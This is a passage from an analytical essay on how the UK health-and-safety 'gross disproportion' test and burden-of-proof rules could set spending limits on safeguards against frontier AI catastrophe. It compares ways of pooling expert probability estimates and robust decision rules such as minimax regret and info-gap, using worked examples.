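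A company gains nothing by starting from a lower estimate if the regulator holds every company to the same highest estimate. If the company starts at 1 in 100,000, the £50 million safeguard's ratio exceeds 10 by a factor of 83, but the estimate could be too low by a factor of 1,000, so the company still can't justify refusing the safeguard. If the regulator instead allowed every company a fixed factor of 3, the company with the low estimate could justify refusing. An AI regulator who copied HSE's figure without its reasoning would therefore reward companies for making optimistic estimates.

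The rule is harder to apply when several inputs are uncertain. Suppose the share of risk removed and the size of the loss could also each be three times higher. If the regulator multiplies all three uncertainties, the combined factor is about 285, and refusing the £1 billion safeguard is no longer justified. But if the errors are independent, all three inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together. Independent errors are usually combined by adding the squares of their logarithms, which gives a factor of about 44, and the refusal is still justified. HSE's checklist does not specify a method. Multiplying the extremes seems too harsh for AI, because people who think catastrophe is likely often think safeguards are less effective.

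### Section 40

Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 also places the burden of proof on the duty holder. Anyone accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, arguing that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975).

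The Court of Appeal upheld section 40 in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002). David Davies ran a plant hire firm, where a reversing vehicle crushed a subcontractor to death. After his conviction, he argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence. According to the law firm CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, the court accepted that a defendant might be convicted despite a reasonable doubt, but found the burden justified, necessary and proportionate.

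Some of the court's reasons apply well to AI developers. Duty holders choose to run a regulated commercial activity, and in complex cases they may be the only ones with the expertise to show what was practicable. But the court also thought that the relevant facts would be within the defendant's knowledge. A developer knows what its safeguards cost and how its models performed in tests, but it has no special knowledge of the probability of catastrophe. The court also relied on the fact that defendants did not risk imprisonment. Parliament introduced that risk for individuals in 2008, though a company cannot go to prison.

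The prosecution must first prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached the safety standard. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* confirms that a reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm is enough, so the prosecution need not wait for a disaster. A prosecutor might therefore prove that a model created a risk without proving how large it was, and the developer would then have to prove that further safeguards were not reasonably practicable.

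Section 40 is nevertheless less demanding than HSE's factor-of-3 rule. A defendant with a burden of proof normally has to show only that its case is more likely than not. If a court treated every order of magnitude between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 as equally likely, it would think it about 64% likely that the probability was below 1 in 1,200, so the company could lawfully refuse the £50 million safeguard. A court that averaged the estimates could decide the other way. An inspector using HSE's rule would reject the refusal, because she would ask whether it was justified at the highest credible probability.

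No law yet applies ALARP to frontier AI, so Parliament would also have to decide whether to include a version of section 40. It could go further and require a company to justify its refusal on every credible estimate.

### HSE's procedures for deep uncertainty

HSE's policy is to invoke the precautionary principle when uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment. Under that principle, lack of scientific certainty is not a reason for failing to act. *Reducing risks, protecting people* requires both good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, and uncertainty that prevents assessors from evaluating the outcomes with enough confidence. Good reason can come from similarity to a known hazard or from a sound theoretical explanation, which other experts test where necessary.

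AI catastrophe arguably meets both conditions. It has no close precedent, but researchers have proposed causal explanations that other researchers take seriously, and the published estimates justify little confidence in any single figure. A sceptic could reply that the explanations contain too many untested steps to count as sound.

Where the conditions are met, HSE's assessors construct "credible scenarios", which move from the most likely worst case towards the worst case possible as uncertainty grows. If they are very unsure how likely an event is, they assume it will happen and concentrate on its consequences. For example, they might assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer, and so control it strictly.

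This works well for choosing controls on a chemical, but it does not produce a usable probability for the gross disproportion test. If assessors assume that the catastrophe will happen within a year, the company would have to spend up to £60 billion on a safeguard that removes 30% of the risk. If they assume that it will happen once in the next 75 years, the limit is £800 million a year. The company would therefore have to adopt the £1 billion safeguard under the first assumption but could refuse it under the second.

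HSE wrote the procedures to explain its own decisions, not to instruct duty holders. They are more useful to an AI regulator deciding which controls to require than to a company deciding whether it may refuse one. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of its framework for tolerable risk (HSE, 2025).

### What a burden of proof settles

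A critic could say that the burden of proof does not answer the charge of undecidability, because the sceptic and the pessimist still disagree about the risk and the burden only determines which of them loses as a result. Someone with the lowest estimate will still regard almost all of the £50 million as wasted.

The table shows how much the test's result depends on who bears the burden of proof. It uses a disproportion factor of 10 and the same range of probabilities as before.

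| Who must show what | Probability that decides | Most the company must spend a year |
|---|---|---|
| Company must justify refusal on every credible estimate | 1 in 100 | £600 million |
| Company must show that refusal is more likely than not justified (all orders of magnitude equally likely) | 1 in 3,200 | £19 million |
| Regulator must justify the safeguard on every credible estimate | 1 in 100,000 | £600,000 |

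The critic is right that these rules don't establish the probability. But the test requires only a verdict that competent assessors can share, and a burden of proof can supply one. A sceptic who thinks an estimate of 1 in 100 is credible but wrong can agree that the company has failed to justify its refusal. Courts do much the same when they acquit a defendant who may be guilty. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the evidence behind British regulations, cites government guidance that gives the precautionary principle the similar purpose of allowing a policy decision despite scientific uncertainty.

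A burden of proof also affects what evidence people produce. To refuse the £50 million safeguard under HSE's rule, a company would have to show that the highest credible probability is below 1 in 1,200, so it has a reason to fund research that might show this. If the burden fell on the regulator, the company would have a reason to leave the question unresolved.

Assessors still need to agree on which high estimates are credible, but they no longer need to agree on the lower end of the range or on which estimate is best. If the highest credible figure is the concerned group's median in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, the company must adopt the £50 million safeguard, but if it is the tournament experts' median, the company may refuse.

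### Letting the highest estimate govern

Many people will find it unreasonable that one alarmed expert could outweigh a hundred calm ones. The highest answer in a survey also tends to rise with the number of people surveyed, so a regulator could make the rule stricter by asking more people. This is a good reason to use the median of an informed group, or a percentile fixed in advance, instead of the highest answer.

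The choice matters less at the top of the range than at the bottom, because no probability can exceed 100%. In the follow-up, the highest individual forecast was less than three times the concerned group's median, whereas the sceptics' median was 1,200 times the lowest individual forecast. A rule that depends on high estimates is therefore less sensitive to one extreme answer than one that depends on low estimates. But it can still be very expensive if the high estimate is wrong, as can the worst-case rules of decision theory.

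"Credible" also has no precise definition. HSE's conditions for precaution help a regulator decide whether a hazard deserves attention, but not whether its probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. She could partly solve this by choosing the experts and the method before anyone knew the price of a particular safeguard, publishing the resulting upper estimate, and applying it to every developer until new evidence justified a change. People would still dispute the choice of experts, but neither side could adjust the estimate to suit the case.

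### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If the loss is large enough, a very small probability can seem to justify any cost. *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004) quotes a parody in which a blogger multiplies the minute probability of an attack by moon men by the enormous harm it would do, and concludes that the only rational course is to annihilate the moon. Healy adds that Posner used much the same method in earnest. Bailey reports that the economist William Nordhaus objected similarly to his colleague Martin Weitzman's work, which he thought implied that the world would pay $10 trillion to avoid a 1-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid impact.

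A finite value for the loss prevents that result. If the deaths of everyone on Earth are valued at £16 quadrillion, removing a 1-in-100-billion chance of that loss is worth £160,000, and a disproportion factor of 10 raises the spending limit to £1.6 million. HSE also filters out some remote risks before any calculation. It would not normally expect a duty holder to consider the collapse of a well-built, well-maintained building, but it makes an exception for events such as severe earthquakes at major hazard sites, where the consequences could be catastrophic. HSE also requires good reason to expect harm, which would rule out an attack by moon men.

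AI catastrophe probably passes that filter, and if it does, the objection is strong. The most sceptical participant in the follow-up gave a probability of one in a million by 2100. Even on that estimate, a company would have to spend up to about £600 million a year on a safeguard that removed 30% of the risk of extinction. For losses this large, the required spending comes mainly from the value placed on the loss, and a rule about the highest credible probability adds little to it.

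The total cost may be smaller than these limits suggest, because HSE starts each assessment from the duty holder's present situation. Suppose a company can buy a series of safeguards at £50 million a year each, and each removes 30% of the remaining risk. At a probability of 1 in 100 and a factor of 10, it could stop after seven safeguards if the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, and after 46 if it would kill everyone. The loss is 800,000 times larger, but the cost rises only from £350 million to £2.3 billion a year. This result depends on a supply of effective safeguards that may not exist. If they ran out while the risk was still high, the company might have to pay for very expensive measures with small or doubtful effects.

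A society that did this calculation separately for every possible catastrophe could also commit itself to spending more than it can afford. According to the American Economic Association, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that governments should consider all potential catastrophes together, because each affects how much it is worth spending on the others. The gross disproportion test cannot do this, because it applies to one duty holder's measures, whether or not that duty holder can afford them.

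### Counting caution twice

HSE intends the disproportion factor partly to compensate for imprecise estimates, so a company could object that a regulator who uses both the highest credible probability and a factor of 10 counts the same uncertainty twice. In the AI example, using both would require the company to spend up to 316 times the expected benefit at the midpoint estimate.

HSE intends some of this overlap, because its checklist applies the allowance for uncertain inputs on top of the disproportion factor. The factor also has other purposes, such as giving more weight to safety where the risk is high, so replacing it entirely would remove more than the double counting. Even if it had no other purpose, a factor of 10 could not cover a 32-fold uncertainty by itself.

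The complaint has more force for expensive safeguards. If the highest probability already allows for all the uncertainty, and the regulator lowers the factor to 1, the most the company must spend falls from £600 million to £60 million a year. The company would still have to adopt the £50 million safeguard, but could refuse one that cost £100 million. If the regulator thought that only part of the factor was an allowance for uncertainty, she might lower it to 3 when using the highest probability, which would set the limit at £180 million a year.

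## Pooling the estimates or applying a robust decision rule

A regulator who does not want the highest credible estimate to decide every case could average the estimates and run the gross disproportion test on the result. She could also keep the estimates separate and use a robust decision rule, which is designed for choosing when people cannot agree on a single probability. Most of these methods give a definite limit on what a company must spend, but for the same catastrophe that limit ranges from £600,000 to £600 million a year, depending on the method.

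### Three kinds of average

In the earlier example, a catastrophe would kill 10,000 people and a safeguard would remove 30% of the risk. At a disproportion factor of 10, the most a company must spend on the safeguard each year is £60 billion times the annual probability of the catastrophe. Suppose four assessors put this probability at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

| Method | Pooled annual probability | Most the company must spend a year | £50 million safeguard |
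|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 360 | £167 million | Company must adopt |
| Median | 1 in 1,800 | £33 million | Company may refuse |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 3,200 | £19 million | Company may refuse |

The arithmetic mean follows from the ordinary rules of probability if the regulator believes that one of the four assessors is right but has no idea which. Each figure then has a one in four chance of being correct, and the expected harm is the average of the four expected harms. This suits a test that compares a cost with an expected benefit. But the highest estimate accounts for 90% of the total, so if the other three assessors all lowered their estimates to zero, the limit would fall only from £167 million to £150 million.

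The geometric mean multiplies the four estimates and takes the fourth root, which in effect averages their orders of magnitude. It makes sense if assessors are as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. Also, if all four learn the same fact and agree on how strongly it points towards catastrophe, the regulator gets the same answer whether she averages before or after they revise their estimates. (Strictly, this is true of the geometric mean of the odds, which is almost identical for probabilities this small.) The arithmetic mean lacks this property. But one very low estimate can pull the geometric mean down a long way. A fifth assessor who said 1 in a billion would cut the limit from £19 million to £1.5 million, whereas the limit under the arithmetic mean would only fall to £133 million.

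The median is unaffected by how extreme the outlying estimates are, so a fifth assessor has the same effect on it whether she says 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. But it still depends on who takes part. Adding a fifth assessor with an estimate at the low end lowers the limit to £6 million, while adding one at the high end raises it to £60 million, which reverses the verdict on the £50 million safeguard.

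Published estimates produce the same split. Pooling the medians of the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up gives a limit of £78 million with the arithmetic mean and £12 million with the geometric mean. The choice of average can matter less within a single survey. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the mean answer was less than twice the median.

Equal weights are hard to defend if some experts are better than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method, the classical model, that weights experts by tested accuracy. Analysts ask each expert questions to which only the analysts know the answers, and the expert replies with ranges. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they claim. Those who do badly enough get no weight.

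For AI, the assessors' scores would have to differ sharply to change the decision. In the four-assessor example, the arithmetic mean would stop requiring the £50 million safeguard only if the weight of the assessor who said 1 in 100 fell from 25% to below about 5%, with the other three sharing the rest equally. But the test questions would have to concern the near future, and the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about that. People who give similar answers get similar scores, so the weights might barely change.

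Averaging also leaves the estimates as speculative as they were. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that putting a number on a guess can make it look like a measurement. If so, a weighted average of such numbers can probably look even more like one.

### Choosing without a single probability

If the regulator keeps the estimates apart, she can treat each as a possible state of the world and compare the outcomes of adopting and refusing in each. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls choosing among the remaining options the fundamentally hard part. For the £50 million safeguard, the rule excludes neither option, because adopting is better if the probability is 1 in 100 and refusing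 is better if it is 1 in 100,000.

A unanimity rule, under which an option wins only if it is better on every estimate, therefore gives no verdict anywhere between £600,000 and £600 million, which is the same range that was already contested. The regulator could add a default for cases without unanimity, but the default would then decide those cases, just as a burden of proof does.

Minimising the worst expected loss does give a verdict. Write *p_low* and *p_high* for the lowest and highest admissible estimates, and count harm at *D* times its value to keep the test's bias towards safety. A company that refuses has an expected loss of *D × p × L*. A company that adopts pays *C* and keeps the risk that the safeguard fails to remove, so its expected loss is *C + D × p × (1 − r) × L*. Both are largest at *p_high*, so adopting has the smaller worst loss when

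*C ≤ D × p_high × r × L*

which is £600 million in the example. HSE's rule for uncertain inputs sets the same limit if the regulator keeps the disproportion factor at 10 and holds every company to the highest credible estimate.

Minimax regret instead looks at how far each option could fall short of the best choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an option's maximum regret as its greatest distance from the best available result in any state. A company that refuses regrets it most if the probability turns out to be *p_high*, when it has missed a net benefit of *D × p_high × r × L − C*. A company that adopts regrets it most at *p_low*, when it has wasted *C − D × p_low × r × L*. Adopting has the smaller maximum regret when

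*C ≤ D × r × L × (p_low + p_high) / 2*

which is about £300 million. For the £50 million safeguard, the largest regret is £550 million if the company refuses and £49 million if it adopts, so it must adopt.

In effect, the regulator has taken the arithmetic mean of the lowest and highest estimates and ignored the rest. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives a similar result for a choice between a familiar policy and an uncertain new one. In that case, the minimax-regret choice is the one a planner would make if her average estimate for the new policy were the midpoint of its possible range.

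The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighting the worst and best cases according to how pessimistic the decision maker is. If the highest estimate gets a weight of *w* and the lowest gets the rest, the limit is about £600,000 plus *w* times £599 million, so it can fall anywhere in the contested range depending on the choice of *w*.

| Rule | Most the company must spend a year |
|---|---|
| Minimise the worst expected loss | £600 million |
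| Minimise the largest regret | £300 million |
| Hurwicz, 25% weight on the highest estimate | £150 million |
| Hurwicz, 5% weight on the highest estimate | £31 million |
| Decide on the lowest estimate alone | £600,000 |

Anyone who gives the highest estimate a weight above about 8% would require the £50 million safeguard, but no fact about AI determines that weight.

The limits under the first two rules never differ by more than a factor of 2, because the average of two positive numbers is at least half the larger one. When the estimates are far apart, both limits depend almost entirely on the highest, so the most sceptical assessor has almost no influence. For example, replacing the lowest estimate of 1 in 100,000 with zero would reduce the minimax-regret limit by only £300,000.

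A twofold difference between the limits can still change the verdict. If the regulator lowers the disproportion factor to 1 because a rule this cautious already allows for uncertainty, the limits become £60 million and £30 million, and the £50 million safeguard is required under one rule but not the other.

The worst-case rule also depends on how the regulator describes the choice. The calculation above compared total losses. If she looks instead at the net benefit of adopting, relative to refusing, the worst case is that the probability is only 1 in 100,000 and the company wastes almost all its money. The rule would then let the company refuse anything that costs more than £600,000. In the choice that *Using Ordinal Voting* examines, a planner who maximises the worst outcome keeps the familiar policy whatever the evidence suggests about the new one. Minimax regret avoids this problem because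 it compares the options with each other in each state, and that comparison is the same under both descriptions.

### When the worst case should decide

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. The philosopher John Rawls defended it for cases where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers whether regulators should use the rule for problems such as AI.

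His main worry is the second condition. He thinks that eliminating the worst that AI could do would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. His example is a technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or losses of $10 million. Maximin implies banning it to avoid the possible $10 million loss. Minimax regret favors allowing it, because wrongly banning it could cost $2 billion, far more than the $10 million that wrongly allowing it could cost.

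That worry applies much more to a ban on frontier AI than to the safeguards that the gross disproportion test usually covers. A company that adopts the safeguard pays £50 million a year and keeps its model. If the safeguard causes no long delay, Rawls's second condition is nearly satisfied, at least for a company with revenues in the tens of billions.

Economists have also objected that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that the objection depends on probabilities the decision maker does not have. But he accepts that a version of the objection could work when the uncertainty is bounded, for instance when everyone agrees that the probability is between 0.02% and 0.05%. The probability in the AI example is also bounded, though the bounds are a factor of a thousand apart. Minimising the worst expected loss is less exposed to the objection than pure maximin, because it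 multiplies the harm by the highest admissible probability instead of treating the catastrophe as certain.

### Adding an option can reverse the choice

An option that nobody would choose can change the minimax-regret verdict, because it can change the best result available in some state. Suppose the company proposes a third option, refusing the £50 million safeguard and scrapping an existing one. Scrapping the existing safeguard would save £520 million a year and raise the probability of catastrophe by 60%. The table gives net benefits with harm counted at ten times its value.

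| Option | Net benefit at 1 in 100 | Net benefit at 1 in 100,000 | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the safeguard | £550 million | −£49 million | £49 million | £568 million |
| Refuse it | 0 | 0 | £550 million | £550 million |
| Refuse it and scrap the old one | −£680 million | £519 million | – | £1,230 million |

The company must adopt when it has two options, but adding a third gives refusing the smallest maximum regret, even though the new option itself has the largest. The new option makes adopting look worse because, if the risk is tiny, the company has forgone a saving of £519 million as well as wasting its £50 million.

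A company could exploit this by proposing reckless alternatives it does not intend to pursue. A regulator would need a principled reason to exclude them. HSE's practice of starting each assessment from the duty holder's present situation might provide one, but it would not help with a dispute over which new safeguards belong on the list.

Partial adoption could also be added to the options. Suppose a company could apply a safeguard to any share of its models, with cost and risk reduction both proportional to that share. If a £400 million safeguard had to be adopted in full or not at all, minimax regret would allow the company to refuse it. If the company could divide it, the rule would require it for a third of the models. For the £50 million safeguard, the requirement would fall from all of the models to 92% of them. The regulator would no longer be answering the question in *Edwards*, which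 was whether the owner had an excuse for leaving a precaution out.

### Info-gap analysis

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for decisions in which analysts have an estimate but do not know how wrong it could be. Ben-Haim (2025), in *Info-Gap Theory*, applies it to the "innovation dilemma", a choice between a promising new policy and a standard one whose effects people understand better. The analysis has four steps:

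1. Start from the best available estimate.
2. Set a minimum standard that the outcome must meet.
3. For each option, widen the range around the estimate until the option fails the standard somewhere in that range.
4. Choose the option that tolerates the largest error.

Suppose the starting estimate is 1 in 3,200 a year, the geometric mean of the four assessors' figures. The standard could be that the company's costs plus the expected harm, with harm again multiplied by ten, stay below a limit. The next table shows the highest probability at which each option meets this standard, for each of two possible limits.

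| Limit on annual cost and weighted harm | Refuse the £50 million safeguard | Adopt it | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,800 | Refuse |
| £500 million | 1 in 400 | 1 in 311 | Adopt |

Under the stricter limit, refusing the safeguard is more robust, because the safeguard alone costs half the limit. Adopting it is more robust if the limit is above about £167 million. The extra judgement that info-gap analysis requires is therefore partly a choice of limit, and HSE has no figure that would settle it.

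The analysis also needs a trustworthy starting estimate. With the £500 million limit, refusing tolerates an error of about 8 times if the estimate is 1 in 3,200. Starting from the company's estimate of 1 in 100,000 makes refusing look very safe, because it then tolerates an error of 250 times, but the highest of the four estimates is 1,000 times the company's.

In this simple case, the starting estimate changes how safe each option appears but not which one ranks first. Under a different standard, it can also determine the choice. Suppose the decision should be correct under the gross disproportion test, which has a break-even probability of 1 in 1,200. If the starting estimate is 1 in 3,200, adopting is wrong from the outset, and refusing remains correct until the probability is about 2.7 times higher. If the starting estimate is 1 in 500, adopting remains correct until the probability is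 2.4 times lower. Two assessors with these estimates would reach opposite decisions, and each would find their own robust.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician and the theory's most persistent critic, makes a general version of this objection in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*. He argues that info-gap's measure of robustness is a simple case of maximin that considers only values near the estimate, so it cannot deal with severe uncertainty. This seems right for AI catastrophe, where people mainly disagree about what the estimate should be. Info-gap analysis is more useful once people roughly agree on an estimate, such as how much work a jailbreak takes.

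### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, does not start from a single estimate. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes its aim as making better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts build a model, list the possible policies, and test each one in many plausible futures. They then look for the conditions under which each policy does badly and use what they find to design better policies.

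*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) works through an early example, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They measured the regret of each policy under 1,611 combinations of plausible parameter values, then concentrated on the five parameters that mattered most. The combined policy did best when the probability of high climate damage and the probability that the economy would depart from standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale were both moderate or large.

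A small version of this for the £50 million safeguard could vary three inputs: the annual probability (the four assessors' values), the share of the risk the safeguard removes (10%, 30% or 90%), and the number of people the catastrophe kills (3,000, 10,000 or 30,000). That makes 36 futures.

| Annual probability | Futures in which the test requires the safeguard |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 of 9 |
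| 1 in 10,000 | 1 of 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 of 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 9 of 9 |

The table shows at which probabilities the other inputs matter, but not what the regulator should do. Lempert and his co-authors wrote in 2006 that the method "does not determine the best strategy". At 1 in 1,000, a better estimate of how well the safeguard works could settle the case. At 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, none of the values that the analysts tried for the other inputs would change the answer.

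To get a verdict, the regulator needs a further standard, such as how many futures the safeguard must pass in. It passes in 16 of 36, or 44%. If she adds rows for 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, it passes in 16 of 54, or 30%, even though she has no new evidence about AI. Counting futures treats them as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this concern about robustness in general, since any measure of it seems to bring back the probabilities that the analysts thought they lacked.

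They think the concern may have an answer, and they use voting theory to defend the related aim of finding a policy that does well enough in many futures rather than an optimal policy. Each future is like a voter who approves of every acceptable option, and the policy with the most approvals wins. The analogy explains why a regulator might prefer an acceptable policy to an optimal one, but she would still have to decide which futures to include.

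### Requiring more confidence when the stakes are higher

In *Confidence and decision* (2013), the economist Brian Hill bases a decision rule on the principle that a probability judgement should influence a choice only if the decision maker is confident enough in it for the stakes involved. She can rely on her best guess in a minor decision, but in a major one she uses only judgements in which she has great confidence. Those judgements rule out fewer probabilities, so more estimates remain admissible.

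Climate scientists already report their findings in a form that suits this approach. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, cites the official assessment of equilibrium climate sensitivity, a measure of how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. The best estimate is 3°C. Scientists have high confidence that sensitivity is virtually certain to exceed 1.5°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. A policymaker facing low stakes could rely on both limits. At higher stakes, she might have to drop the upper limit and consider values above 5°C.

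Nobody has graded AI estimates this way, but published figures can illustrate the idea. The next table assigns three ranges from the earlier examples to three levels of stakes and applies either the worst-case rule or the unanimity rule within each.

| Stakes | Admissible annual probabilities | £50 million safeguard under the worst-case rule | Under the unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 2,600 (tournament medians) | May refuse | May refuse |
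| Medium | 1 in 65,000 to 1 in 390 (follow-up medians) | Must adopt | No verdict |
| High | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 (hypothetical range) | Must adopt | No verdict |

Under the worst-case rule, higher stakes make the regulator stricter, much as HSE wants the disproportion factor to rise with the risk. A drawback of the unanimity rule is that she becomes less able to decide as the decision becomes more important. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, develops a theory with this feature, in which a person has no settled preference whenever her confidence is too low for the stakes.

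The method needs a ranking of the estimates by confidence and a scale that connects stakes to confidence. Both are open to dispute. A company would say that the stakes are low because £50 million is a modest sum, and a regulator would say that 10,000 lives are at stake. The regulator seems to have the better case, because the stakes of a choice surely include what happens if it goes wrong.

### Uses in AI policy so far

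Most recent work on AI that draws on these ideas uses them to argue for caution or to organise a decision. No published study appears to have used any of them to calculate a spending limit for a particular AI safeguard.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal argument for a worst-case rule. It applies Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to AI and concludes that the possible consequences would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. The principle includes a preference for the cheapest effective means of reducing a risk, so it helps somewhat in choosing between safeguards, but it does not set a point at which a company may stop adding them.

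Gibson and Tang, of Harvard Kennedy School, review methods for cases where the costs and benefits of AI regulation are very uncertain and the harm could be nearly existential. They consider break-even analysis, the precautionary principle and real options analysis, which puts a value on being able to delay, expand or abandon a policy later. They conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution and stay willing to reopen decisions. Applying a gross disproportion test would still require specifying how far to err on that side.

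*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) comes close to a regret analysis. It lists the consequences if governments make the wrong decision about an international treaty to halt work that could lead to superintelligence. Humanity becomes extinct if they wrongly refuse the treaty, whereas if they wrongly sign it, their countries forgo the economic, military, scientific and medical benefits of frontier AI and may fall behind any country that does not comply.

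Minimax regret would compare these two regrets, though the list doesn't quantify either. On almost any ordinary valuation of human life, the regret from extinction would be larger, so the rule would favour signing. But the comparison includes extinction only because somebody has judged it a realistic result of continuing, so a sceptic would reject the list before applying the rule.

Other proposals concern how to plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that policymakers use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising around a single figure, and prepare for inconvenient futures as well as comfortable ones. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* suggests a software model that would generate thousands of scenarios for testing AI policies, similar to Lempert and colleagues' approach.

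*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) gives a formal result for a different kind of ignorance. Its regulator has beliefs about the harm a technology might do but does not know what the developer will learn privately. Her best protection against the worst case is a limit on research and development that she adjusts as her beliefs change. The paper mentions AI catastrophe as one of the extreme risks to which the model could apply. Since the limit depends on her beliefs about harm, it would be as open to dispute as those beliefs.

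Climate research shows what a fuller application would involve. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates the regret of each candidate policy across 100 states of the world and selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. It also tries minimising average regret. It finds that allowing for errors in the models favours cutting emissions faster. The researchers could do this because their models assign a welfare level to every policy in every state. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI safeguards affect the chance of catastrophe.

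### Has the dispute only moved?

One objection to all these methods is that they replace an argument about probability with an argument about method. For example, a company must adopt the £50 million safeguard under the arithmetic mean, minimax regret or the worst-case rule, but may refuse it under the median or the geometric mean. Competent people defend each of these methods. Since anyone can work out in advance what result each gives, companies and campaigners would probably argue for the one that suits them.

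Fixing the method in advance would not prevent all manipulation. *Identification Design* (2025) studies someone who controls what information a decision maker receives. In a standard class of models that compare treatments, that person can make any single option the minimax-regret choice, whatever the truth is. The result fails if the decision maker can randomise between options. But AI developers control much of the evidence about their own models, and a regulator could hardly decide at random whether to require a safeguard, so the weakness might matter in practice.

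Even so, a dispute about method is easier to settle than one about probability. Parliament can decide how cautious companies must be when experts disagree, but it cannot establish by statute how likely an AI catastrophe is. The disproportion factor is already a choice of this kind, and it has lasted for decades even though no one has proved that 10 is the correct number.

Choosing among the plausible methods also narrows the dispute. A rule that uses only the lowest estimate, or a Hurwicz rule that gives it nearly all the weight, conflicts with a law that makes the duty holder justify refusing a safeguard. Without those rules, the limits in the example run from £19 million under the geometric mean to £600 million under the worst-case rule, a factor of about 32, compared with 1,000 for the original contested range. Every remaining rule would require a company to adopt a £5 million safeguard,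 although the most sceptical assessor thinks it grossly disproportionate.

The charge is more damaging when it concerns which estimates to admit. For the two rules that depend most on the highest estimate, that choice matters far more than the choice of rule:

| Estimates admitted | Limit under the worst-case rule | Limit under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament medians | £23 million | £13 million |
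| Follow-up medians | £155 million | £78 million |
| Hypothetical range | £600 million | £300 million |

Both rules allow a company to refuse the £50 million safeguard in the first row, and both require it in the other two. The rules give different results only if the highest admitted estimate is between about 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 600 a year, or roughly 6% to 12% by 2100. The expert panel's 10% for rapid AI progress falls in that range, so if a similar figure applied to this smaller catastrophe, the choice of rule would matter.

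A regulator needs some view of probability to decide which estimates to admit. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who turned Rawls's conditions into a precautionary principle, would count only "realistic" threats. Sunstein points out that anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must have some idea of its probability. A regulator takes a side in the original dispute whether it includes or excludes the concerned group's estimate of 1 in 390.

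The worst-case rule, like HSE's rule for uncertain inputs, at least gives her a narrower question, because only the high estimates matter. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that methods of this kind work best when experts, decision makers and the public develop solutions together. A court could later review whether she had chosen her experts fairly and explained whom she left out, which judges are more used to doing than estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

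## Verdicts that do not rest on a probability of catastrophe

HSE decides most cases without estimating how likely an accident is. Its inspectors first ask whether the duty holder has adopted the controls that HSE already accepts for that hazard. They turn to a calculation mainly when no such controls exist, or when they are out of date or a poor fit. A regulator of frontier AI could try to follow the same order, but would have far fewer accepted controls to start from.

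### Good practice comes first

HSE calls these accepted controls good practice. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (HSE, 2003) uses the term for standards that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when a duty holder applies them appropriately to a relevant case. They can come from approved codes of practice, government guidance, standards bodies or trade associations. HSE may also recognise unwritten practices that are well established in an industry. Approved codes carry the most legal weight, because a court will find a company at fault for ignoring one unless the company shows that it complied with the law in another way.

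HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the sole argument in an ALARP decision, and that a company cannot use one to undermine good practice. Under HSE's checklist, a company can depart from good practice only if it shows "unequivocally" that its alternative is at least as effective. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, quotes the underlying principle that controls must meet authoritative good practice "irrespective of situation based risk estimates".

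Suppose a regulator recognised the £50 million safeguard from the earlier examples as good practice. The company could no longer refuse it by putting the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. It would have to offer an alternative that removed at least 30% of the risk. The sceptic and the pessimist could then argue about which safeguard worked better without stating a probability of catastrophe.

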